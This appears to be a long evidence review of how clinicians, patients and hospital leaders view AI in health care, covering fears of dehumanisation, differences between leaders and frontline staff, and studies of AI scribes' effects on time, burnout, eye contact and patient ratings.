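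The Swedish nurses learned things from talking with patients that a diagnosis doesn't include. One nurse said that of two patients with heart failure and swollen legs, one may want every available treatment, while the other would rather live with the swelling than wear support stockings. The nurse said an AI would have to take such wishes into account, as nurses do by listening. A nurse could record the preference for software to use, but only after someone had heard it from the patient.

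These accounts explain why clinicians don't want to work from the record alone, but they don't show how good clinicians are at reading patients. In a British study included in Huotari and colleagues' review, a member of staff said that you can sometimes tell just by looking at a patient that things will end badly. But people tend to remember the times when such a feeling was right, and none of these interview studies checked the impressions against what happened to the patients.

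### Bad news and empty rooms

In the Northern Irish study, it was members of the public who wanted a person to deliver bad news and to support them when they needed it. One, who had been diagnosed with cancer, said that people use apps to relax, "but if you have a problem, you need a person". The clinicians talked more about what they learn from seeing patients face to face.

The clinicians worried about staff disappearing. A radiographer's biggest fear was that having a scan would become like using a passport photo booth, with a curtain, an automated voice and an instruction to put your hand on the X. The oncologist imagined that in 50 years hospitals might have cut funding for nurses, leaving patients without their own specialist nurse.

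The study was about software that helps read scans and decide which patients are most urgent. Both clinicians feared what might follow if it worked well and hospitals used it to save on staff, so greater accuracy wouldn't ease their fear and might strengthen it. They weren't describing what AI does in lung cancer care now, and a hospital could use the software and still have a doctor explain every diagnosis.

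### Earlier systems that took time

Some scepticism about AI comes from experience with older software. The Swedish nurses said that their digital systems hadn't reduced their workload or given them more time with patients. One estimated that documentation and computer systems took up between half and three-quarters of their time, and the nurses feared that AI would add to this. They had also seen some patients get on well with automatic medicine dispensers, while others sent them straight back or threw them down the stairs.

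*Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Bogdanffy, Mundzic and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 studies of 238 primary care clinicians, many of them general practitioners. In two Canadian studies, bad experiences when electronic health records were introduced had also made clinicians more sceptical of AI. This fits the Health Foundation's finding that a growing minority of NHS staff think their existing technology makes care worse.

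This argument is more persuasive than a general dislike of machines because it draws on the experience of the people who make it. But the comparison with AI may be unfair, since electronic records gave clinicians more to type, whereas developers designed AI scribes to remove typing. The experience with electronic records is more relevant to the question of who gets the time that software saves. A stroke survivor who worked as a volunteer told Amann and colleagues that he couldn't imagine staff getting more time for patients, because he saw the health system automating work to cut personnel costs.

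### More time, more empathy or less emotion

Other interviewees expect AI to bring them closer to patients, though some of them also fear that it will dehumanise care. A Turkish midwife in Huotari and colleagues' review doubted that machines could form the emotional bond that midwifery requires. The midwife also said that AI could reduce midwives' workload and let them focus on the patient, provided they used it as a support.

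An Australian GP quoted in Bogdanffy and colleagues' review looked forward to "getting my eyes off the screen" and said that with less documentation, "you can either spend more time with the patient or see more patients".

Bogdanffy and colleagues rated their confidence in each of their 21 findings. They rated only one "low", the fear that AI could harm the relationship through a lack of human connection, because just two studies supported it. They had moderate confidence in the finding, drawn from eight studies, that clinicians think AI could improve empathy, communication or confidence.

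The eight studies and the two can't be weighed directly against each other, because the positive finding combines several hopes, including patients' confidence in their doctor. The reviewers cite only two studies for greater empathy, and one of them also supports the fear of lost connection. The low rating for this fear reflects too little evidence about it, rather than evidence that clinicians don't share it.

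The most unusual argument in Huotari and colleagues' review is that care with less emotion might be better. It came from an American clinician who was not a doctor but may have been a nurse. The clinician worked in liver transplantation, where teams decide which patients to put on the waiting list, and said that emotion can influence these decisions for good or ill. The clinician argued that a machine "takes the emotion out of it", and that its decisions wouldn't depend on whether a patient was rich or poor, black or white.

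Human warmth may not always make care more humane, because staff may feel more sympathy for a patient who is grateful and well-spoken than for one who is rude or has missed appointments. A program that ignores charm could be an improvement for the less likeable patient.

The main objection is that a program can discriminate without feeling anything if it has learned from unfair past decisions. Clinicians in six of Bogdanffy and colleagues' 13 studies worried about bias. A clinician in the stroke study thought AI could make decisions fairer by reducing the influence of sympathy, or of how vital a patient seems, but questioned whether the result would always be more humane. The same clinician wondered whether a fair system would give less to someone whose smoking had contributed to their stroke, given that addiction limits free choice. Emotional distance may help a team decide who gets a liver,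 but a patient who doesn't get one still needs someone kind to explain why.

### Small samples and older tools

Interview researchers often choose people for their relevant experience rather than at random, which is called purposive sampling, and usually stop when new interviews no longer produce new themes. This works well for collecting the range of arguments, but not for counting how many people support each one. Karnehed and colleagues recruited all their nurses from two thinly populated municipalities. Rainey and colleagues interviewed people who had already answered a survey about AI and volunteered to say more.

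Amann and colleagues gave participants a short story about a fictional patient whose doctors used AI, and asked about ethical issues if participants didn't mention them. The questions may therefore have prompted some of the concerns in that study.

A Spanish study suggests that at least some staff raise this fear unprompted. For *Digital Health Competence and Attitudes Toward AI Among Health Care Professionals* (Jimenez-Garcia, Domingo-Pozo and colleagues, 2026), 229 professionals, only 18 of them doctors, completed a questionnaire that included an open question about AI at work. Loss of human touch was one of the themes in their written answers. Still, the researchers classed most of the answers as positive (134 of 228), with 25 negative, 28 mixed and 41 uncertain or unclear. Because they used a questionnaire rather than interviews, they couldn't ask anyone to explain a vague answer.

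A more serious limit is that many interviewees had never used the AI they were discussing. None of the participants in the stroke study mentioned direct experience of medical AI in their work or treatment, and most of the Swedish nurses had little or none. Their comments about AI are therefore mostly expectations, although they speak from experience about wounds, conversations and existing computer systems.

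The evidence is also older than its publication dates suggest. Amann and colleagues finished their interviews in February 2020. Bogdanffy and colleagues searched for studies up to February 2024, and three of the 13 studies they found were published between 2003 and 2013 and were about decision support that didn't use machine learning. Huotari and colleagues searched up to December 2024. Both reviews appeared in 2026, but neither could include studies of the most recent AI scribes or of programs that hold spoken conversations with patients.

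Some of the clinicians' arguments still apply whatever the software can do. A wound has a smell, and a frightened patient may want a familiar nurse. Claims that AI can't understand what patients say, or can't answer without confusing them, depend much more on which AI the speaker had in mind.

### Clinicians who have used AI

Interviews with nurses in Jordan offer some evidence about whether using AI changes what clinicians say about it. For *Application of artificial intelligence in nursing practice* (Almagharbeh, Alfanash and colleagues, 2025), researchers interviewed 25 nurses and held three focus groups between September 2023 and May 2024. Eighteen of the 25 had used AI at work. The nurses described using it for tasks such as monitoring intensive care patients and handling data.

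Twenty-one of the 25 nurses said that AI freed them to spend more time on direct patient care. Only 18 had used AI, so at least three of the 21 must have been describing what they expected. The Swedish nurses, by contrast, feared that AI would bring more administration.

The Jordanian nurses also had complaints based on their own use of AI. In one focus group, nurses said that an AI system sent them alerts about patients but that they still had to enter the data by hand in the hospital's main system, which felt like "double the work". Many nurses said that AI lacks the empathy that patients need, and some still feared, after using it, that it would take over the personal side of nursing.

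The study's table of participants lists only 11 nurses, although the study reports 25 interviews and quotes a twelfth person, so its figures are best treated as approximate. The researchers didn't compare the 18 AI users with the seven others, or interview anyone both before and after they started using AI. The nurses mostly used tools that monitored patients and processed data, so their views may not apply to software that talks to patients.

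The few interviewees in Northern Ireland who had used AI don't seem to have changed their views sharply either. The oncologist there had used it extensively in a previous job and was open to software that turns a consultation into a letter, but also valued seeing patients face to face and worried about the future of specialist nurses.

Jimenez-Garcia and colleagues found that professionals in Spain with positive views of AI rated their digital skills higher than those with negative views did, averaging 3.11 against 2.75 on a four-point scale. This doesn't show that training would reduce the fear, since people who are keen on AI may acquire more digital skills. The researchers also asked about digital skills in general, and a nurse can be very good with computers without having worked with AI.

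## How hospital leaders and frontline staff differ

Hospital leaders are the executives, managers and clinical heads who decide whether and how their hospitals buy and use AI. They tend to be more optimistic about AI than the staff who treat patients, but the gap is modest because most clinicians are optimistic too. Whether leaders also worry less about dehumanisation is largely unknown, since few researchers have asked them how they think AI will affect relationships with patients.

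### What leaders want from AI

Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, asked 67 non-profit American health systems in autumn 2024 to rank six goals for AI. Forty-three replied, usually through an executive in charge of information systems. The most popular goal was reducing the burden on staff and making them more satisfied, which 72% ranked first or second. Patient safety and quality (56%) and efficiency (53%) followed. Few ranked profit margins, market share or patients' experience in the top two.

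These answers suggest that executives don't only want to cut costs, though helping tired staff is also a goal that sounds good in a survey. Relational care wasn't on the list, and the closest item, "patient experience", can also cover waiting times and parking. The six possible barriers to using AI didn't include harm to relationships either, so an executive who worried about impersonal care had no option to express it.

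Leaders in China spoke more openly about money and rivals. Zhi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 senior leaders from three large hospitals in August 2024 and again in February 2025 for *Evolving Perceptions and Attitudes to Adopting Generative AI in Professional Settings*. All 32 supported generative AI both times, but at first many were unwilling to spend hospital money on it. One director said that investing in new technology carried risks and that it was hard to see how adopting AI would help their career.

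Six months later, several leaders were planning AI purchases or had begun AI projects. They had tried the software themselves, the Chinese model DeepSeek had become famous, and other hospitals were already using AI. "We will fall behind if we don't do anything," one said. Relationships with patients don't appear among the study's themes. All the leaders knew the lead researcher professionally, which may have made them less willing to criticise AI.

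Hirsikorpi, Hammarén and colleagues (2026), in *Transformative promise and implementation challenges*, reviewed 16 studies with 1,099 participants, 90% of them managers. The managers hoped for faster processes, better decisions, lower long-term costs and a stronger competitive position. They worried about the initial expense, data security, bias and losing control of decisions. Many wanted AI to support human judgement rather than replace it. The review excluded studies of AI in patient care, so it couldn't have found much about relationships.

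Some surveys of leaders are too general to show whether they share clinicians' fears. *ETHICS of AI Adoption and Deployment in Health Care* cites one from 2025 in which 95% of senior health care leaders expected generative AI to transform the industry, but a transformation could make care either warmer or colder.

### How wide the gap is

The best direct comparison is an online survey from December 2025, commissioned by Wolters Kluwer (2026), a company that sells AI tools to clinicians. It covered 262 administrators and 256 clinicians in US hospitals and health systems. In total, 94% of administrators and 80% of clinicians agreed that AI would significantly improve health care within five years, including 48% of administrators and 34% of clinicians who strongly agreed. Most of the remaining clinicians were neutral, and only 4% of all clinicians disagreed.

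Both groups also named patient safety most often as their top concern. The next most common was inaccurate outputs among clinicians and privacy among administrators. But the question about improving health care was general, and people can expect AI to improve care and still expect it to distance them from patients, as the Health Foundation's survey of NHS staff showed.

A Turkish survey appears to show a much wider gap. Büyükkaya, Altındiş and Ünlü (2025), in *Attitudes and Familiarity of Hospital Administrative and Medical Staff Towards Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 152 of the 208 staff at two private hospitals in March 2023. They reached all 23 administrative staff and 103 of the 120 nurses, but only 26 of the 65 physicians. There were 23 questions about AI, each with the options "yes", "no" and "partially". Only 8.6% of respondents used AI at work. The three occupations differed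 significantly on three questions:

| Question | Administrative staff | Physicians | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI offer a competitive advantage in delivering care? | 94.2 | 57.1 | 77.5 |
| Do you know about AI in customer relationship management? | 95.5 | 68.9 | 74.4 |
| Do you know about AI in recruitment and selection? | 68.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |

These figures are almost certainly mean ranks, although the paper presents them as percentages of people. The statistical test ranks all 152 people by their answers and calculates each group's average rank. The figures can't be percentages, because at least 68.9% of every group would then have said yes to the question about customer relationships, and only 13.2% of the whole sample did.

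A high rank doesn't indicate enthusiasm here either, because the questionnaire numbered the answers 1 for "yes", 2 for "no" and 3 for "partially", so groups with higher ranks gave fewer yeses. For competitive advantage, the published ranks match the overall totals only if 7 of the 23 administrative staff (30%), 20 of the 26 physicians (77%) and 50 of the 103 nurses (49%) said yes. This is the opposite of the paper's conclusion that administrative staff were the most optimistic. Administrative staff do seem to have known more than the other groups about AI in customer relations, though mostly only "partially".

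Even if the paper's conclusion were right, it would be about business, and a manager who thinks AI will help her hospital compete might still expect patients to feel less cared for. The other two questions in the table are about knowledge, and none of the 23 is about bonds with patients. Of the whole sample, 45.4% expected AI to cause high unemployment in health care, and the paper reports no significant difference between occupations on this.

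In Britain, worry about AI seems to fall with seniority. Healthcare Management's *Three-quarters of healthcare professionals fear AI could replace roles* describes a survey of more than 1,000 professionals by the software firm Propel Tech, in which 80% of early-career workers but only 65% of senior leaders expected AI to take over most kinds of work from humans. Senior respondents were also less worried that AI might do more harm than good. These comparisons cover all sectors, so many of the senior leaders have never run a hospital. In health care and related public services, 75–80% of respondents believed that AI could replace roles, but that figure combines leaders and juniors.

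Propel Tech sells software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its co-founder argues in Quinn's *AI Anxiety Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest* that well-designed AI systems are the way to win trust. The firm's surveys also differ widely on what leaders think. The headline figure in theHRDIRECTOR's *“AI will never replace people” says 84% of senior executives* comes from an earlier Propel Tech survey of 800 professionals. Either many executives have changed their minds or their answers depend heavily on the wording.

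### From a savings target to a shorter consultation

In the interview study mentioned in the first section, Horvath and Lorincz did ask leaders about dehumanisation. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 20 people based in Hungary, including doctors (several of whom were also managers), health care managers, economists, lawyers and people from industry. The interviewees' international experience was mostly in Europe. Horvath and Lorincz identified 20 factors that could make care more or less humane: eight in national policy, five in the organisation and seven among individuals. The examples below are shortened from theirs.

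| Level | Factor | Care becomes more humane if | Care becomes less humane if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Regulation | Rules protect patients and make someone accountable | Compliance takes up staff time |
| Policy | Political leadership | Government coordinates AI to improve care | Government promotes AI as a way to cut staff |
| Policy | Workforce | AI relieves overstretched staff | AI replaces them |
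| Policy | National data systems | Doctors find a patient's history quickly | Doctors juggle several systems |
| Policy | Financing | Funding rewards prevention and long-term results | Funding rewards cheap, standardised care |
| Policy | Access | AI brings care to places short of doctors | Rich cities get most of the benefit |
| Policy | Culture | Developers adapt AI to patients' values | Standard protocols ignore beliefs about ageing and death |
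| Policy | Population change | Monitoring helps older people stay at home | AI replaces their human company |
| Organisation | Strategy | The hospital uses AI to solve a clinical problem | The hospital buys AI to look innovative |
| Organisation | Leadership | Managers test tools with staff | Managers impose tools from above |
| Organisation | Workplace culture | Staff can criticise a tool openly | Staff feel threatened and use it half-heartedly |
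| Organisation | Hospital IT | Systems share data | Old systems distract staff from patients |
| Organisation | Training | Staff learn about ethics as well as technology | Training covers only the technology |
| Individual | Clinicians' trust | Clinicians can see how a tool reached its advice | The tool's reasoning is hidden |
| Individual | Patients' trust | Staff explain how they use AI | Patients can't tell what the AI does |
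| Individual | Digital skills | Confident users help the others | People without the skills lose independence |
| Individual | Emotional readiness | Less paperwork eases exhaustion | Complicated tools add stress |
| Individual | Empathy | Clinicians use saved time to listen | Clinicians hand emotional tasks to AI |
| Individual | Understanding of AI | Clinicians can judge its advice | Clinicians follow it uncritically |
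| Individual | Doctor–patient interaction | AI helps patients take part in decisions | AI dictates the decision |

The factors can also trigger one another, making care colder without anyone deciding that it should be. For example, a government that wants to contain costs might promote AI as a way to employ fewer people. Its hospitals then set targets for the number of patients they treat, so managers judge an AI tool by how much it speeds up the clinic. A doctor whose software summarises each patient's history in seconds gets shorter appointments. She reads the summary, gives the result and calls the next patient.

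One interviewee warned that patients who get little time with the doctor will be unhappy even if the treatment works, especially if they pay privately. Another thought that a doctor's personal diagnosis and treatment plan often affect patients much as a psychologist would.

A hospital could use the time AI saves for longer appointments. Horvath and Lorincz ask whether saved time will lead to longer consultations or just make short ones normal, and they conclude that it depends on deliberate choices by policymakers and hospital leaders. They associate market-driven systems with cost-cutting, but their own interviews suggest that a private clinic whose patients think they are paying for attention has a financial reason to protect it, while a public hospital with a long waiting list has a good reason to shorten visits.

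The chain is plausible, but it is based on what experts expect. The study didn't follow a savings target through a real hospital. Horvath and Lorincz chose people for their expertise in AI and health care, though some had never used AI directly. These experts can explain how a budget rule might affect a ward, but their views may not match those of an ordinary hospital manager, and those who develop or advise on AI may have a professional interest in its success.

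The professional groups had largely the same main hopes and fears, which suggests that leaders can share the fear of dehumanisation when asked about it. However, senior physicians trusted AI less, and lawyers and consultants talked more about regulation. The senior physicians' distrust contrasts with the British pattern, perhaps because doctors grow more confident in their own judgement as they become senior, whereas managers become responsible for a budget.

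### Resistance, jobs and judgement in a teaching hospital

For *Evidence-based action plan for integrating artificial intelligence in an academic medical centre* (2026), Jafri, Majid and colleagues interviewed 18 leaders and faculty members at Aga Khan University in Karachi, Pakistan, and held a workshop with 22 people, including students. They collected the data between May 2023 and early 2024, so the views predate many current tools.

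Interviewees consistently predicted that staff would resist AI for fear of losing their jobs. Some thought the fear was mistaken, since AI would create new jobs or support existing roles. Even those who welcomed AI worried about clinical judgement. They expected AI to give doctors faster access to information, but feared automation bias, deskilling and less personal accountability for decisions. One warned that patients could suffer if untested software replaced the clinicians who act as "gatekeepers".

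Another said that AI speeds up diagnosis but "makes the doctor's day slower", because doctors have to check its work. A manager who looks only at how quickly results come back could easily miss this extra work.

Many leaders in teaching hospitals are also doctors, so the same person can have a manager's enthusiasm for AI and a clinician's scepticism about it. One interviewee wanted leaders to say clearly that the move to AI was "non-negotiable", but had seen many algorithms without enough evidence to justify using them, and said that clinicians would need substantial resources to test them on local patients.

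Jafri and colleagues set out to produce a plan for introducing AI, using a model of organisational change that compares people's emotions to an elephant that leaders must motivate. This way of thinking comes naturally to leaders, but it can make an objection look like a lack of motivation. For example, a nurse who objects to a tool because it keeps giving false alarms needs a better tool. The plan partly allows for this, since it includes testing algorithms locally. Relationships with patients were not among the study's four main themes.

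### Why leaders may be more hopeful

Leaders may be more hopeful because they know more about AI. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 77% of administrators used AI frequently or relied on it for most of their work, compared with 44% of clinicians. Administrators were also more likely to have helped write or review their organisation's AI policies (30% against 9%). Many clinicians feel poorly prepared. In a survey covered by Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds*, only 18% of doctors and 46% of nurses rated their institution's AI training positively.

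People who use AI more tend to like it more. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Health Care Professionals’ Perceptions of AI in Clinical Practice*, surveyed 2,235 staff at two American academic health systems, mostly in late 2024. Daily users had 3.7 times the odds of occasional users of expecting AI to make work more enjoyable rather than make no difference, after adjusting for job, gender and age. But this may be because people who already like AI use it more. Staff under 30 were more sceptical than older colleagues, and three-quarters of these younger staff rarely used AI at work.

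The Chinese interviews are evidence against the idea that knowledge explains leaders' support. In August 2024, all 32 leaders supported generative AI, but only 17 could correctly describe it and give examples of its use. By February 2025, 29 could describe it. Greater knowledge may have helped persuade some of them to spend money on it, but they already supported it in general.

Leaders may also be less exposed to the harm. Administrators in the Wolters Kluwer survey used AI more than clinicians for data analysis, predictions and administrative tasks. If a staffing forecast is wrong, the manager has to correct the plan, but the nurse on shift has to explain to a patient why nobody came. Leaders can see savings in the accounts, but may never hear from a patient who felt ignored. In the survey by Poon and colleagues, 74% of health systems always measured how much staff used an AI tool, but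 usage does not show how the tool affected staff's conversations with patients.

Executives also have to balance the budget, fill vacancies and keep up with other hospitals, whereas a nurse's duty is to the patient in front of her. The Chinese leaders talked about all of these executive duties except filling vacancies. This difference could explain why leaders talk so much about efficiency, even if they care as much about kindness as nurses do. However, researchers often ask leaders about resources and strategy, so the interviews probably make these seem more important to leaders, compared with relationships, than they are.

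Differences in exposure and duties seem to explain the gap more convincingly than a difference in knowledge, but the evidence for all three is indirect. Managers may also have been more optimistic about technology before they became managers. A researcher could test these explanations by following clinicians as they move into management, or by comparing executives who still treat patients with those who don't. Training staff would narrow the gap only if a lack of knowledge caused it. If the cause is exposure, executives may need to spend more time on the wards where staff use the tools.

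## Whether AI note-taking gives time and attention back to patients

AI scribes are the best test yet of the hope that AI will make care more humane, because they take over a routine task that makes it harder to look at the patient. So far they have saved clinicians a little time. Clinicians who use them also feel less drained and more attentive, but patients notice little or no difference.

### How the record drew eyes to the screen

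Doctors who type during a consultation have to keep looking away from the patient, and those who type their notes later often do so at home in the evening. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, cite research in which physicians spent more than half their working day on the electronic health record and only a quarter of their time face to face with patients. Olson and colleagues attribute much of the increase in time spent on electronic records to health care reform, online portals for patient messages, patients' right to read their notes, and rules requiring doctors to enter orders by computer.

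*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) analysed the computer logs of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems. Before they had AI scribes, primary care clinicians spent about an hour in the electronic health record for every hour of scheduled appointments, and surgical specialists spent about 45 minutes.

Clinicians who later got a scribe had been spending 7.4 hours in the record for every eight hours of appointments, but only 2.7 of those hours on documentation. They spent the rest on tasks such as answering patients' messages, dealing with test results and reading old notes. Even a scribe that did all the documentation would cut their time in the record by little more than a third.

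### From recording to checked note

In the six health systems that Olson and colleagues studied, the clinician picked the appointment from the day's schedule, asked the patient for permission and started recording. The software transcribed the conversation and drafted a note in the usual medical format. The clinician read and edited the draft, and could select any passage to see the transcript or hear the recording behind it. The software then copied the text into the record.

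Checking matters because drafts contain mistakes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that outpatient clinicians in an Australian hospital trial accepted 58% of drafts unchanged, but it also reports some hallucinations, or content the software made up. A high acceptance rate may mean that the drafts were good, or that busy clinicians didn't read them closely.

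### Topol's hope and the reply to it

In his book *Deep Medicine* (2019), the American cardiologist Eric Topol argues that the greatest opportunity AI offers medicine is to restore "the human touch" between patients and doctors, which he ranks above reducing errors or workloads. He expects AI to take over many of doctors' everyday tasks, giving doctors more time with patients, which would allow deeper conversations and more compassion. Many clinicians interviewed about AI hope for the same.

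Sparrow and Hatherley (2020), in *High hopes for Deep Medicine?*, reply that Topol describes what AI makes possible but neglects what hospitals are likely to do with it. A for-profit hospital earns more by treating more patients, so it will fill any time saved with appointments. A public hospital has a more respectable reason to do the same, since it seems unfair to keep people waiting. Minutes per patient are also much easier to measure than care, and organisations tend to concentrate on what they can measure.

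Topol himself warned that hospitals might use the extra efficiency to "squeeze clinicians more", and wrote that clinicians would have to stand up for their patients to prevent it. Sparrow and Hatherley hope clinicians will do so, but doubt that they would succeed. They expect AI to make some of doctors' skills redundant, shift power towards the people who run the computer systems, and help managers monitor doctors' performance, all of which would weaken the profession just when it needed to resist. They also point out that American doctors failed to stop the spread of badly designed electronic records.

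Sparrow and Hatherley also argue that AI could lead hospitals to demand more data, as happened when computers made information easier to record. They add that doctors learn what is troubling a patient while asking routine questions, so software that gathers the answers automatically could remove an opportunity for care.

The second of these hardly applies to AI scribes, which leave the doctor to ask the questions. Evidence on the first is mixed. Notes grew 7% longer in a Hawaiian pilot, but scribes made notes shorter in a study of emergency doctors.

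In 2020 they also thought that extracting the meaning of a real consultation, with its accents and slang, remained a formidable challenge for AI. AI scribes now do this well enough to produce usable drafts, though a sound recording still misses body language. The economic argument still applies when the software works well, because the more time a scribe saves, the more time the hospital has to fill.

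### How many minutes a scribe saves

For *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, the physicians with Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group. Those with DAX cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

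This doesn't prove that Nabla is the better product, since the margins of error overlap and physicians thought the two performed about equally well. Physicians used their scribes in only about three visits out of ten. The researchers compared whole groups, including visits without a scribe, so the saving may have been larger in the visits where physicians used one.

Time savings are much larger in simulations. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians spent 36.3% of a simulated visit on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one. This reduction is probably closer to what a scribe can achieve in a suitable visit than to what it achieves for a clinic over a year.

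The time saved also depends on what an AI scribe replaces. Some American doctors already have a human scribe, who listens and writes the note for them. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of research, includes a study of 710 emergency visits in which doctors spent longer on an adult patient's notes with an AI scribe (4.3 minutes) than with a human one (1.8 minutes).

### Less exhaustion, for reasons nobody fully understands

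Burnout is lasting exhaustion and detachment caused by work, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. A detached clinician is more likely to treat patients with the indifference that Haslam associated with medicine.

The best evidence that scribes reduce it comes from a 24-week trial in Wisconsin, described in Afshar and Baumann (2026), *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers randomly divided 66 outpatient practitioners, most of them physicians, into three groups that started using a scribe six weeks apart. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, those still waiting serve as a comparison and everyone eventually gets the tool.

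Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that practitioners spent about 22 minutes less a day on notes with the scribe, and their scores for exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment rose slightly, but not enough to meet the trial's threshold for statistical significance. Fulfilment might have risen more clearly if scribes had restored the kind of relationship that Topol describes.

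The main score combines exhaustion with disengagement, so it doesn't show how much either one improved. The participants had volunteered and knew when they had the scribe, which may have made some of their answers more positive. In the UCLA trial, measures of exhaustion and workload improved with both scribes, including the one that didn't clearly save time, but the researchers want larger trials to confirm this.

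Olson and colleagues reported a similar improvement from a weaker design. They surveyed clinicians before and after 30 days with a scribe, and burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% among the 186 in the main analysis. The study had no control group, so a quieter month could have produced some of the drop. Of 451 participants, 179 didn't complete both surveys, and those who disliked the scribe may have been less likely to finish. The answers weren't anonymous, and the scribe's maker, Abridge, sent the survey at five of the six health systems.

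In a Hawaii pilot, Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*) followed 79 clinicians who used a scribe for three months, again with no control group. The share reporting burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, which was not a statistically significant change. That nine-point drop isn't very different from the 13 points in the larger study, but with 79 people it could be chance. The researchers also analysed the before and after answers as though they came from different people, which makes a real change harder to detect. The result is better read as uncertain than as evidence that scribes don't help.

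The Hawaiian clinicians felt they had saved far more time than the computer logs showed. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only six did. Yet among the heaviest users, logged work outside normal hours fell by less than four minutes a day, a change that wasn't statistically significant. Clinicians' reports of saved time are therefore poor evidence of how much time they have to give to patients.

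They may still be good evidence of relief. The clinicians' average rating of how rushed they felt fell from 14.6 to 6.1 on a 20-point scale. Harvey and colleagues suggest the scribe reduces clinicians' mental load, presumably because they no longer have to memorise one patient's details while listening to the next. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of Rotenstein and colleagues' study, also thinks the minutes saved are too few to explain the fall in burnout. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, she calls for research into how scribes change the way clinicians deliver care.

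### Less than a minute of eye contact

In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) had observers sit in the consulting room at Singapore General Hospital and time where clinicians were looking, which computer logs can't show. The observers watched nine clinicians from seven specialties in 169 consultations, 78 with the hospital's own AI scribe and 91 without. Each clinician chose one clinic session with the scribe and a similar one without it, and the same observer attended both.

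Clinicians looked at the patient for 69.6% of the visit without the AI scribe and 77.1% with it. Eight of the nine clinicians made more eye contact when using the scribe. Clinicians' time at the computer, including work just before and after the visit, fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient.

A larger share of a visit isn't necessarily much more time, though. Multiplying the average length of a visit by the average share of eye contact gives a rough idea of the minutes involved:

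| | Without scribe | With scribe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visit | 11.5 minutes | 10.9 minutes | −0.6 |
| Share spent looking at the patient | 69.6% | 77.1% | +7.5 points |
| Looking at the patient | about 8.0 minutes | about 8.4 minutes | +0.4 |
| Looking elsewhere | about 3.5 minutes | about 2.5 minutes | −1.0 |

On these figures, the clinician spent a minute less looking elsewhere, but the patient gained only about 24 seconds of eye contact, because the visit was also slightly shorter.

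Multiplying averages gives only an approximate result, because the amount of eye contact clinicians make may depend on the length of the visit. The difference in visit length could also be due to chance. If visits really stayed at 11.5 minutes, the gain would be about 50 seconds. Either way it is less than a minute, though a patient might value those seconds if they come while she is describing what frightens her.

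The clinicians weren't randomly assigned to sessions with or without the scribe, so they may have picked sessions that suited it. They and the observers also knew when it was on, and a doctor may look at her patients more if she knows someone is timing her. All nine were experienced users, so the result is probably close to the best this scribe could do. Tan and colleagues conclude that scribes shift clinicians' effort towards patients but don't speed up the clinic. The shift seems real but small, and these clinicians already looked at their patients for more than two-thirds of the visit without AI.

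### What patients notice

Three studies published in 2026 compared patients' ratings of clinicians with and without an AI scribe. Harvey and colleagues used routine patient surveys from a hospital group in Hawaii. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) also used routine surveys, from 14 emergency departments in one American health system. *Ambient AI Documentation and Patient Satisfaction in Outpatient Care* (Davis, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings of 49 clinicians in Rochester, New York, before and after they started using a scribe.

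| Study | What patients rated | Without scribe | With scribe | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and colleagues | Clinician definitely listened carefully | 92.6% | 93.2% | No |
| Kashiouris and colleagues | Doctors took the time to listen (top rating) | 76.6% | 82.0% | Yes |
| Kashiouris and colleagues | Likely to recommend (top rating) | 75.0% | 77.6% | No |
| Davis and colleagues | Concern for questions or worries (out of 100) | 94.3 | 96.2 | Yes |
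| Davis and colleagues | Overall experience (out of 100) | 93.7 | 95.0 | No |

None of the ratings fell, so these studies don't support the fear that a recording device in the room makes patients feel less heard. The Hawaiian figures cover clinicians who used the scribe in at least 60% of their notes. More than nine in ten patients already gave these clinicians the best answer, which left little room for improvement. The clinicians themselves said they were clearly more able to give patients undivided attention, so patients may not have noticed a change that felt large to their doctors.

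The two clear improvements are weaker evidence for the scribe than they appear, because emergency clinicians used it for only 8.6% of their notes and chose when to do so. They may have used it for patients who could hold a conversation, and those patients are also the most likely to feel that someone listened. Kashiouris and colleagues adjusted for age and urgency but couldn't adjust for how talkative a patient was.

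In Rochester, the rating for concern rose most among clinicians who used the scribe in less than half of their visits. If the scribe caused the improvement, frequent users would probably have gained more. Davis and colleagues suggest that occasional users may save it for visits that need the most conversation, but they couldn't link ratings to particular visits, and their study had no control group.

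Patients are more positive when researchers ask them about the scribe itself. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, a survey of 2,202 patients at Stanford Health Care in 2025, 70.1% found the scribe helpful and 73.6% preferred their clinician to use it again. Patients interviewed during the Wisconsin trial described clinicians as more present and attentive, but only 20 of the 856 people invited took part.

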